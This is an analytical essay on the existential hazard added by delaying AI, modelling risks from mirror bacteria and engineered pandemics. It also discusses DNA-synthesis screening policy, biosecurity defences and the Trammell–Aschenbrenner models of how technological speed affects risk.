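Governments have done much less. As of July 2026 they had not yet set out any policy response, according to *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations. Its four co-chairs include the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen and the president of the European Research Council. Existing rules may not help much in the meantime. Tucholski (2026) argues in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells* that oversight based on lists of known organisms and sequences is poorly suited to newly designed cells.

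Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, doubt that restraint alone will keep people from making mirror bacteria. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they write that a scientist might reject the warnings or think the risks controllable, and that a government might imagine the bacteria would make a usable weapon. Few people could make them while the work needs major investment and new discoveries, but that number will grow as the steps become routine, just as the number of people able to misuse ordinary biotechnology grows.

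### A hazard that begins partway through a delay

The hazard from mirror bacteria has a different shape from any hazard path so far. It stays at zero until creation becomes possible, then rises with the chance that someone does it. The simplest model has two factors:

yearly hazard = chance that somebody creates mirror bacteria that year × chance that their creation ends in existential catastrophe

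Suppose the work becomes possible at the start of 2037, that there is a 0.2 percent chance each year from then on that somebody does it, and that one creation in ten ends in existential catastrophe. The hazard from this source is then zero through 2036 and 0.02 percent a year from 2037. Delaying AI from 2030 to 2035 adds no risk from this source, while delaying it from 2037 to 2042 adds 0.1 percent, equal to one year at the customary rate for all non-AI risks combined.

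This model assigns all of the danger to the year of creation, even if the catastrophe takes much longer to unfold. That fits the RAND researchers' view that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. If so, safe AI that arrived a year later might be too late, and the danger added by a delay depends on whether the creation happens during it.

The immunologist's objection suggests a second model, in which the world can contain mirror bacteria for a long time, with some chance of failure each year. The hazard in a given year is the chance that somebody has created them by then, times the yearly chance of existential catastrophe once they exist. Suppose the chance of creation is again 0.2 percent a year, and the chance of existential catastrophe is 2 percent a year after that. A five-year delay that starts when creating them becomes possible adds a 0.05 percent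 risk, and a ten-year delay adds a 0.19 percent risk. Doubling the delay nearly quadruples the risk because it allows more time both for somebody to create the bacteria and for containment to fail afterwards.

For a short delay, the start date matters more than the exact hazard on either model, as it did for the jump in the earlier table. Averaging over twenty years would include risk that a delay from 2030 to 2035 does not involve.

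### Three paths from 2027 to 2047

The paths use the same period and form as the nuclear ones. The chance of a pandemic is the yearly chance that a deliberate act or an accident starts a pandemic that kills at least ten million people. Severity is again the chance that such an event is an existential catastrophe. The mirror hazard also changes in a straight line once it has begun. In every path, vaccines, monitoring and screening of DNA orders stay as they were in 2026. Improving them would lower every path. Hazards are in chances per million per year.

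| Path | Pandemic hazard, 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | Mirror hazard, 2037 | 2047 | Twenty-year total, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Central | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 0.085 |
| High | 100 | 440 | 1,000 | 230 | 1,000 | 1.6 |

On the low path, the chance of a pandemic stays at 0.05 percent a year and the severity at 0.2 percent. This is close to the yearly rate implied by the superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament. Benchtop machines sell poorly, and the practical barriers that stopped most of the novices in the Boston trial hardly change. Either no one can make mirror bacteria until after 2047, or everyone who could make them refrains.

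The central path starts with a 0.2 percent chance of a pandemic a year. State programmes and accidents account for 0.15 points of this, and small groups for the other 0.05. As in the opening example, the part from small groups grows fivefold by 2047. The rest stays constant, so the total doubles to 0.4 percent. Severity is 1 percent throughout. The result is near what the biorisk experts' total to 2100 implies if the hazard doubles every twenty years. The path assumes that the IFP dates for benchtop machines are roughly right, but that the machines stay expensive and skill remains scarce. It also assumes that making mirror bacteria becomes possible between 2037 and 2057, in line with the range from Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, with a 50 percent chance that it is possible by 2047. Once it is possible, there is a 0.2 percent chance each year that somebody does it. If somebody does, there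 is a 5 percent chance that it ends in existential catastrophe.

On the high path, the yearly chance of a pandemic rises from 0.5 percent in 2027 to 2 percent in 2047. State programmes and accidents contribute a constant 0.3 percentage points, so the whole increase comes from small groups. Machines that make long DNA arrive at the early end of the forecasts and become cheap, and automated equipment takes over much of the work that the novices failed at. Severity rises from 2 to 5 percent as people get better at altering pathogens. Mirror bacteria become possible to make in 2034, the earliest date consistent with the 2024 warning. International restraint weakens, so the yearly chance that someone creates them rises from zero to 0.5 percent by 2047, and one creation in five is existential.

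Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, spread evenly over a century, is about 340 in a million a year. The pandemic hazard on the high path passes that rate in the mid-2030s and reaches the commonly used figure of 0.1 percent a year (1,000 in a million) only at the end of the period. The central path stays far below Ord's rate throughout.

History gives a rough check on the chance of a pandemic. By most estimates of excess deaths, Covid-19 killed more than ten million people, and scientists still dispute whether it came from animals or from a laboratory. If it came from a laboratory, there has been one laboratory pandemic on that scale in the eighty years since 1945, or about 1.2 percent a year, which is more than twice the starting chance on the high path. If it came from animals, there has been none. Covid-19 came nowhere near ending civilisation, so counting it as a laboratory pandemic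 would raise the estimated chance of such pandemics but lower their average severity. The existential hazard would therefore change much less than the chance of a pandemic.

The severity estimate is the least well-supported number in each row. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in a few years, and European society recovered, which suggests that even an appalling pandemic rarely threatens humanity's whole future. A designed pathogen need not have the same limits as natural ones, but researchers are understandably reluctant to discuss in public how far it could exceed them. Readers who think the severity on the central path should be 0.1 percent, or 5 percent, can scale the pandemic columns accordingly.

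For a delay from 2030 to 2035, the combined hazard totals 0.0005 percent on the low path, 0.013 percent on the central path and 0.13 percent on the high path. Nearly all of it is the ordinary pandemic hazard, since mirror bacteria become possible only on the high path in the last year of the window. If safe AI would remove 80 percent of the hazard, the delay adds about 0.01 percentage points on the central path and 0.11 on the high path.

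A delay of the same length from 2040 to 2045 carries a hazard of 0.032 percent on the central path, two and a half times as much, and 0.69 percent on the high path, five times as much. By then, mirror bacteria account for nearly half of the hazard on both paths. With half the weight on the central path and a quarter on each of the others, the expected hazard for all twenty years is 0.44 percent, compared with 0.17 percent for nuclear war.

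New evidence could change which path an estimator favours. A benchtop machine that makes DNA 5,000 base pairs long and sells hundreds of units would support the high path for pandemics, and so would a repeat of the Boston trial in which most of the internet-only group finished. There might be no such warning for mirror bacteria, since Kalra, Crawford and colleagues found few reliable early signs. The present lull in attempts to create them is good news about the next few years but weak evidence about 2040, when the work may be cheaper and different people may be able to do it.

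## Estimating how far better biosecurity lowers the hazard

The pandemic paths for 2027 to 2047 hold vaccines, monitoring and screening at their 2026 levels. Defences will probably improve, so the paths need to be lowered. A simple method is to multiply each year's hazard by the share of existential pandemics that the better defences would not stop. If they would stop a quarter of those that might otherwise begin in 2035, the hazard for 2035 falls to 0.75 of its old value.

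Biosecurity can act at four points. Checks on DNA orders and customers keep dangerous material away from people who would misuse it. Monitoring can reveal an outbreak while few people are ill. Respirators, cleaner indoor air and isolation slow the spread, and drugs and vaccines protect people who are still exposed. Preventing access lowers the chance of a pandemic, and the later defences lower its severity.

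Suppose that better access controls cut the hazard by 20 percent, and that earlier detection, measures against transmission, and faster vaccines then cut what remains by 10, 30 and 20 percent in turn. The remaining hazard is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 40 percent of the original. Adding the four reductions would leave only 20 percent, which is too low because it counts some prevented pandemics twice, such as those that vaccines would have stopped but access controls had already prevented.

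### Defences that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of several defences is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous order in ten. If their misses are independent, one order in a hundred passes both. If both checks compare orders with the same incomplete list, they miss the same orders, and one in ten passes both. Most real cases lie between these. If 5 percent of dangerous orders fall into a gap that both checks share, and each check independently misses a tenth of the rest, about 6 percent pass both, six times as many as if there were no shared gap.

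A buyer looking for a gap in screening will also do better than chance, because one willing supplier is enough. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single poorly regulated company can defeat the precautions of all the others. The biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, restated in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026), are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers and for 90 percent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screen and nine in ten of those do it well, a buyer who picks a supplier at random meets an effective check 72 percent of the time, but one who knows which suppliers to use never does. Sentinel therefore also aims to keep bad actors unsure which companies might let an order through.

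Detection breaks the multiplication rule in another way, because finding an outbreak protects nobody unless people act on it. An early warning removes none of the danger if a government has no respirators to hand out and no vaccine to adapt, but it could prevent most of the deaths if the government has good tools for responding. Estimating the response twice, with and without the warning, is safer than giving detection a fixed multiplier.

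A multiplier for deaths may also be wrong for existential hazard. Vaccines that halve the deaths in an ordinary pandemic might do little against an engineered pathogen, and engineered pathogens probably account for most of the existential hazard. But protecting a few people very well could prevent extinction without changing the death toll much. For example, reliable respirators might keep alive the workers who run power, water and food supplies.

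### Screening in the United States

Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. Over the next few years, private groups wrote software for checking DNA orders and gene companies formed consortia to share it, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the government's first advice, the voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) broadened the advice but kept it voluntary. It recommended for the first time that makers of benchtop synthesizers check both sequences and customers. Gammack, writing from inside a DNA company in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says that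 as a result, responsible firms bear the cost of screening and may lose orders to firms that skip it.

In April 2024 the White House science office made it a condition of federal life-science funding that scientists buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed its screening framework, as described in the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The buyers' duties were due to start on 26 April 2025, according to *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nine days later, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to revise or replace the framework.

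The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. People who receive federal life-science money must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding at once and their eligibility for up to five years. The policy takes effect in stages and reaches full force in October 2027.

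The new policy is stricter on benchtop machines than the 2024 framework, which covered only their sale. A machine must now refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This applies only to new machines, according to biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026). Manufacturers may offer to buy back older machines but need not. Exempting older machines matters less now than it would in 2035, because the machines on sale so far make only short DNA, though Monrad and colleagues warn that new assembly methods make short pieces more useful. They know of nobody who works full-time on securing the machines.

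The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work also depends on funding it may not get, and a future president could revise the policy. Parts of the policy need standards that barely existed a year earlier. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, judged that outside testers could assess only how well companies recognise dangerous sequences. Nobody had yet written measurable standards for checking customers or for reporting suspicious orders to the police.

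Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging Congress to pass legislation that session, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. By mid-November Congress had passed neither S. 3741 nor the House bill, H.R. 10197. Both will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for a combined bill early in the next Congress.

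### Laws proposed and laws enforced

A common mistake is to lower the hazard as soon as somebody announces a rule. In May 2024 it was reasonable to assume that federally funded laboratories would buy only from screened suppliers from April 2025. If the new policy keeps to its timetable, that date was two and a half years too early. A rule's deadline may also pass without effect. A stricter part of the old framework, requiring companies to recognise sequences by what they do rather than what they resemble, was due on 13 October 2026. Eleven days beforehand, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the guidance companies needed had not appeared.

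A proposed law should count toward the estimate in proportion to its chance of working. Suppose S. 3741 or a successor would stop half of all pandemics caused by small groups if suppliers obeyed it. If it has a 40 percent chance of being in force by 2030 and a 50 percent chance of effective enforcement after that, the expected reduction in these pandemics is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Counting the bill as an enforced law would give 50 percent.

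The same caution applies to other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Britain's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make suppliers of risky biotechnology products check their buyers, but it will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers. Its Biosecurity Law of 2021 makes buyers register certain equipment and biological agents, but does not specifically require DNA companies to screen orders.

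Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to comply. This should work for large exporters. But the rules give no incentive to a company that sells only to local or private buyers, and a person trying to avoid screening would look for such a company.

### What screening can achieve

Screening in practice can fall far short of policy. In a test that Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies filled orders that good screening should have stopped. In a computer-based test published in *Science* in October 2025, some proteins redesigned by AI got past the screening software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the vendors shipped fixes before the study appeared, and that the researchers had not shown the designs to be dangerous.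 After the fixes, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. So vendors can repair the software quickly once somebody finds a fault, but an estimator should not assume that a company screens well because it has promised to.

Even perfect screening would do little about state programmes and laboratory accidents. On the central path, small groups account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.20 percent yearly chance of a pandemic in 2027, and for 0.25 points of the 0.40 percent chance in 2047. Screening that stopped half the attacks by small groups would lower the total yearly chance by about 12 percent in 2027 and by 31 percent in 2047. The same law would therefore lower the hazard by a larger share over a long delay than over a short one that starts soon.

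The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how much safeguards would help. The median expert gave a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5 percent when the experts assumed that AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4 percent when they also assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders and that AI companies would keep control of their strongest models and protect them against misuse.

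Safeguards thus removed nearly three quarters of the raised risk, but that fraction should not be applied to the background hazard, because the safeguards mostly undid an increase that AI had caused and still left the risk above the 0.3 percent baseline. The study also combines two kinds of safeguard, so the whole drop cannot be credited to screening.

The experts in the study forecast the chance of a large epidemic, which is very far from extinction. If one such epidemic in 500 were an existential catastrophe, their three forecasts would correspond to existential hazards of 6, 30 and 8 in a million a year. The 500 is a guess, and it affects the answer as much as the experts' forecasts do. The study also provides a check on the pandemic paths. The central path starts with a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people, a hundred times the study's threshold. This is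 consistent with the experts' baseline only if most human-caused epidemics that reach 100,000 deaths go on to reach ten million, which seems unlikely. Someone who trusts that baseline should start somewhat lower than the central path.

### Finding an outbreak early

In an epidemic that doubles every three days, a warning nine days earlier lets the response begin with one eighth as many people infected. The gain from monitoring depends on how much earlier the warning comes and on whether the system can recognise a pathogen that nobody has seen before.

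Most wastewater monitoring looks for known pathogens. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national system began in 2020 and grew to well over a thousand sites, serving roughly 40 percent of the population. The measured lead of wastewater monitoring over clinical data is modest. In New Haven in 2020, Peccia and colleagues found that the coronavirus signal in sewage sludge was zero to two days ahead of positive tests and one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. Testing travellers at airports has sometimes given earlier warning. An American programme reported one new variant of Omicron seven days before anyone else in the country and another 43 days before. In both cases the researchers already knew which virus to look for.

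Metagenomic monitoring sequences all the genetic material in a sample, so it could in principle find a new pathogen. It costs more because human viruses make up a tiny fraction of the material in sewage. Grimm and colleagues found that the amount of sequencing needed varies enormously between viruses, and that respiratory viruses, the kind most likely to cause a fast pandemic, are much harder to detect this way than gut viruses. In 2025 the largest American effort of this kind, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, covered a few dozen sites at most. No one has yet shown that such a network would detect an engineered pathogen before hospitals did.

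The administration's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the CDC's wastewater programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million. Congress sets the budget, so the request is not itself a cut, but it does show that a projection cannot assume monitoring will only expand.

### Blocking transmission

An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and shrinks if they infect fewer. If the average is three, two measures that each cut transmission by 40 percent bring it down to 1.08, and the outbreak keeps growing. A third measure that cuts only 10 percent brings it to 0.97, and the outbreak dies out. A weak defence can therefore matter a lot when it is the last one needed, and hardly at all when the others fall far short. Estimators who give each measure a fixed multiplier on the hazard will miss this.

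Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages airborne microbes. The outer layer of dead skin absorbs most of it before it reaches living cells, so the lamps could run in occupied rooms. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues released bacteria continuously into a room-sized chamber and found that the lamps cut the number in the air by 98 percent. Nobody has measured a comparable cut in infections among people. The nearest evidence comes from a randomised trial of an older type of ultraviolet lamp in four Australian homes for the elderly. Residents had about a tenth fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could have been chance. People would still catch diseases in rooms without lamps, which would limit the effect of installing them in only some places. Few public buildings have far-ultraviolet lamps, and philanthropists have paid for much of the recent research.

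The effect of respirators is better known. American workplace regulators assume that a well-fitted half-mask respirator cuts the wearer's exposure by 90 percent. The effect on a whole population depends on how many people wear them. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues gave out ordinary masks and promoted their use. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent.

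Supply may be the harder problem. Early in 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion masks in a year. The stockpile had grown to about 750 million by January 2022, but the government then gave away 400 million of them. A stockpile of reusable respirators would last much longer, because each one can be used for months. A country buying enough of them for its essential workers would be better evidence of a lower existential hazard than a law or a promising laboratory result.

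### Vaccines in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first Covid-19 vaccine took 326 days. Barnsley and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that a vaccine in 100 days would have prevented about 8.3 million Covid deaths.

The 100 days do not include the time needed to make and deliver billions of doses. After the first authorisations in December 2020, nearly a year passed before half the world's people had received a dose. An epidemic that doubles every three days would double 33 times in 100 days, enough in theory to grow from a single case to eight billion. Real epidemics slow down well before that, but in one this fast a vaccine would still arrive too late for most people. A vaccine is far more valuable if respirators and isolation have already slowed the spread,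 so the two defences should be judged together.

Recent changes in vaccine funding make a 100-day vaccine less likely in the early 2030s than it looked in 2021. In May 2025 the US health department cancelled its contract for Moderna's bird-flu vaccine, which uses messenger RNA (mRNA), and in August it began to wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. It put a similar sum into vaccines made from whole inactivated viruses, an older method that involves growing the virus first. The main advantage of mRNA is speed, since a manufacturer can switch to a new virus by changing the genetic sequence. In December 2025 the international vaccine coalition CEPI agreed to pay up to $54 million for the final trial of Moderna's vaccine, less than a tenth of the value of the cancelled contract.

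### Defences on time and five years late

In the earlier example, engineered pandemics pose an existential hazard of 0.06 percent a year, and wider access doubles that figure in ten years. If a programme of better defences starts in 2027 and gradually halves the share of the danger that gets through by 2037, the improvement cancels the growth and the hazard stays at 0.06 percent. If the same programme starts in 2032, the hazard climbs to 0.085 percent by then and stays there until 2037.

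| Defences | Yearly hazard in 2037 | Total, 2027 to 2037 | Total, 2030 to 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Start in 2027 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Start in 2032 | 0.085 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Starting the programme five years late loses more than two thirds of its benefit over the decade. During an AI delay from 2030 to 2035, a late start loses about four fifths of the benefit, because the defences have had only three years to improve by 2035. If safe AI would remove 80 percent of the hazard, that delay adds 0.24 percentage points of existential risk with defences on time, 0.33 with late defences and 0.35 with none. Assuming an on-time start when the programme in fact starts late would understate the added risk by more than a quarter.

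The programme that starts in 2027 holds the hazard down only until 2037. If access keeps widening at the same rate and the defences stop improving, the hazard then resumes doubling, and by 2045 it is about 75 percent higher than in 2027. Software that recognises dangerous sequences needs regular updates for the same reason.

Halving the hazard within ten years would also be hard. On the central path for 2037, the yearly chance of a pandemic is 0.30 percent, half of it from small groups, and severity is 1 percent. If screening stops a third of the attacks by small groups, and monitoring, respirators and vaccines together cut severity by a quarter, the existential hazard falls from 30 in a million a year to about 19. To reach 15, those last three defences would have to cut severity by two fifths. The estimates of a third and a quarter are both guesses, and the second has less evidence behind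 it because nobody has tested any of these defences against a pathogen capable of ending civilisation.

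## Separating the hazard a delay adds from the hazard that would come anyway

The hazard a delay adds is the difference in total hazard between a history in which advanced AI arrives late and one in which it arrives on time. Any hazard that occurs in both histories cancels out. On the central paths for nuclear war and pandemics, the hazard from the start of 2027 to the start of 2035 adds up to 0.032 percent. But if a delay moves AI from 2030 to 2035, only the 0.021 percent from those five years depends on the delay, and the protective share reduces that further. Counting from 2027 overstates the added hazard by about half.

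The comparison also depends on what else the delay slows. A pause might stop only AI research, or it might also slow biology, chemistry and computing.

### Stopping AI alone and stopping everything

Most proposals for a delay cover only AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a restriction on AI research, with the hope that it will do negligible damage outside AI. If it does, biotechnology and weapons will keep developing during the delay, and the delay will add hazard at whatever level they have reached by then.

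If a slowdown instead stopped all technology, the hazard would stay at today's level until the stop ended. The world would then follow the path it would have taken anyway, with AI arriving at the same stage. The stop would add only the hazard of those extra years, at today's level.

The table compares the two for a twenty-year stop starting now, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today and a protective share of 1. The figures are added hazards in percent.

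| What stops | AI due now, hazard doubling every ten years | AI due now, hazard halving | AI due in ten years, hazard doubling | AI due in ten years, hazard halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.3 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| All technology | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Stopping only AI adds more hazard than stopping everything if the hazard is rising, and less if it is falling. The difference is largest when AI is still some years away, because the years added by delaying AI alone then come later on the path. The columns for AI due in ten years exclude the hazard of those ten years, 1.4 percent on the doubling path, because the world would face it anyway.

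The lower figure on the rising path is not a good argument for stopping everything. A stop that covered safety research would not make AI safer, so the 2.0 percent would come with no benefit.

The hazard might not stay at 0.1 percent either. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* criticises the assumption that society stays the same if technology does. India and Pakistan fought in 2025, and New START expired, but neither event depended on a new invention. Existing knowledge would also keep spreading, so more countries could build nuclear weapons from eighty-year-old designs. The post describes the choice as a tradeoff between risks and does not conclude that progress is always safer.

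### Why standing still is not safe

The main theoretical work on slowing all technology is by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. In their simplest model, the hazard depends on the level of technology, not the date. They combine all technology into a single level, A, so a given level might include both the means to engineer a pathogen and the means to detect it. As technology advances, the world passes through each level once.

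This lets them add up the hazard by level of technology instead of by year:

cumulative hazard = sum over all levels of (yearly hazard at that level × years spent at that level)

The cumulative hazard is the integral of δ(A)/Ȧ over A, where δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and Ȧ is the speed of progress. Faster progress reduces the hazard that each level contributes.

Suppose AI is due in ten years, and the hazard from other sources starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles every decade. The total before AI arrives is about 1.4 percent. If all technology moves at half speed, AI arrives ten years later and the world spends twice as long at each level of hazard. The total doubles to about 2.9 percent, so the slowdown adds about 1.4 percentage points. If only AI is delayed by ten years, the hazard keeps rising, from 0.2 to 0.4 percent a year. That delay adds about 2.9 percentage points, because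 the world faces those higher levels without the protection AI would have provided.

The model allows only two outcomes in the long run. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, and faster progress cannot make it more likely. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough, faster progress brings safety sooner and reduces the total risk, even if the hazard rises for a while.

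Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard was probably lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) uses this to argue against pauses in general, claiming that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true of a permanent freeze with a constant hazard. But at 0.1 percent a year, a five-year freeze adds about 0.5 percentage points to the risk, and whether that is too much depends on what people accomplish in that time.

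### Speeding up one technology alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a counterexample to show why their result fails when one technology speeds up alone. The hazard in year t is A × x, where A is the danger from technology and x is the share of that danger that safety measures fail to remove. These measures improve over time regardless of how technology changes, so x = 1/(1 + t)². If A grows as the square root of (1 + t), the hazard shrinks fast enough that its total over all time is finite. If A instead grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the hazard shrinks too slowly, its total is infinite, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

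Delaying AI alone slows only one technology, so the model's main result does not show whether the delay raises or lowers risk. Slowing AI lowers total risk if AI is mainly a source of danger and laws and safety research improve with time, but raises it if AI is mainly a source of protection and biotechnology grows more dangerous. Most people who favour a pause think AI will be dangerous when it arrives and protective afterwards.

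Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. For example, a programme that puts respirators and better pandemic monitoring in place during a pause lowers the hazard of the pause itself, which a general slowdown would not do.

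### Whether wealth will bring the hazard down

In the simplest model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give no reason to expect the hazard to fall. They concede that if technology has raised the hazard so far, someone who speeds up technology is acting on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. In their fuller model, they do give a reason, which is that people get richer and spend more on safety.

In the fuller model, society chooses what share of its possible consumption to enjoy and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for disease monitoring. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where x is now the share people consume. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume the same share, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their old standard of living and spend all the gains on safety, x halves and so does the hazard.

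A planner chooses x to make people as well off as possible. A poor society consumes everything, while a richer one spends more on safety, so the hazard rises and then falls, a path economists call a Kuznets curve. This happens even if the planner cares little about distant generations. But if extra consumption loses its value too slowly, the hazard never falls far enough and catastrophe is certain.

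The simulation starts in 1949 and treats the 75th year as the present. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard at 0.1 percent a year to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate policy. The hazard rises by 2 percent a year until about 2049, when it reaches roughly 0.16 percent, and then declines. The long-run decline is only about 0.4 percent a year, so the hazard takes more than 170 years to halve. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. A sudden leap that brings all technology forward by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

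The curve rises throughout the delays now under discussion. If safe AI would remove the whole hazard, delaying AI alone for twenty years from the present would add about 2.5 percent in the simulation, compared with 2.0 percent if all technology stopped. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers partly to make the curve easy to read, so the date of its peak is not a prediction. A claim that the hazard will fall in the 2030s needs other evidence, such as stockpiles of respirators.

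The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people assert the fall in hazard with little support. The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Much of the case for treating present risks as supremely important depends on it, because surviving this century would be worth far less if the next were just as dangerous. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis. But he was responding to Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, in which the danger came from consumption. Thorstad thinks the most worrying dangers come from technology itself, and without the link to consumption the draft gives no strong reason to expect them to shrink.

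Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in their 2024 draft that the new model withstands this criticism. The model does answer part of it, since more advanced technology now raises the hazard directly. But the hazard still falls only because β is greater than α, so society can always make itself safer by giving up the gains from new technology. If α were as large as β, no amount of safety spending could lower the hazard while people kept their standard of living. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger because otherwise catastrophe is unavoidable whatever the speed of growth. This is a sensible way to find the cases in which speed matters, but it doesn't show that the world is one of them. Spending probably reduces the danger from natural pandemics, but it is less clear how much it would reduce the danger from a technology that lets one person cause a pandemic.

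In 2020 a commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* relayed another objection, from the researcher Carl Shulman, that the work treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. In reality, a country that gives up a profitable technology bears all of the cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. Rival countries may also build dangerous weapons on purpose.

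Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that if policy is far from ideal, faster growth may do less good or even raise total risk. They answer that slowing technology lowers risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. Wealth makes better safety policy affordable, but governments still have to adopt it, and the record on DNA screening is not encouraging. The United States, one of the richest countries in history, first advised companies to screen DNA orders in 2010, yet private buyers are still exempt.

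In the model, the planner lowers the hazard by restricting dangerous technologies. A pause in AI could be one of those restrictions, so the model is also not an argument against every pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies.

### When speed itself is dangerous

Developing a technology can carry a step risk too, as with a virology experiment or the arrival of advanced AI. The economist Charles Jones compares this to Russian roulette, in which each new technology has some chance of destroying the world. If that chance is fixed, developing the technology later is no safer than developing it sooner, and the only way to avoid the risk is never to develop it. Gan similarly argues that slowing AI down spreads the same gains in capability over more months and leaves the step risk unchanged.

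Running several experiments at once might be more dangerous than running them one after another, perhaps because people have less time to learn from each. Slower progress would then lower the risk from the experiments while raising the risk from everything else. The abstract of the paper's December 2025 version is about the speed that minimises total risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner say is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted by 2PM, the safest speed can be finite, but is never zero as long as the present state of the world carries some danger.

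A speed above zero can still be well below today's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has twenty years of progress ahead of it at the present speed, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Each year's worth of progress also carries a step risk of 0.4 percent at the present speed, and this risk halves if progress slows to half speed. The totals are:

| Speed | Background hazard, % | Step risk, % | Total, % |
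|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Half | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A quarter | 8 | 2 | 10 |

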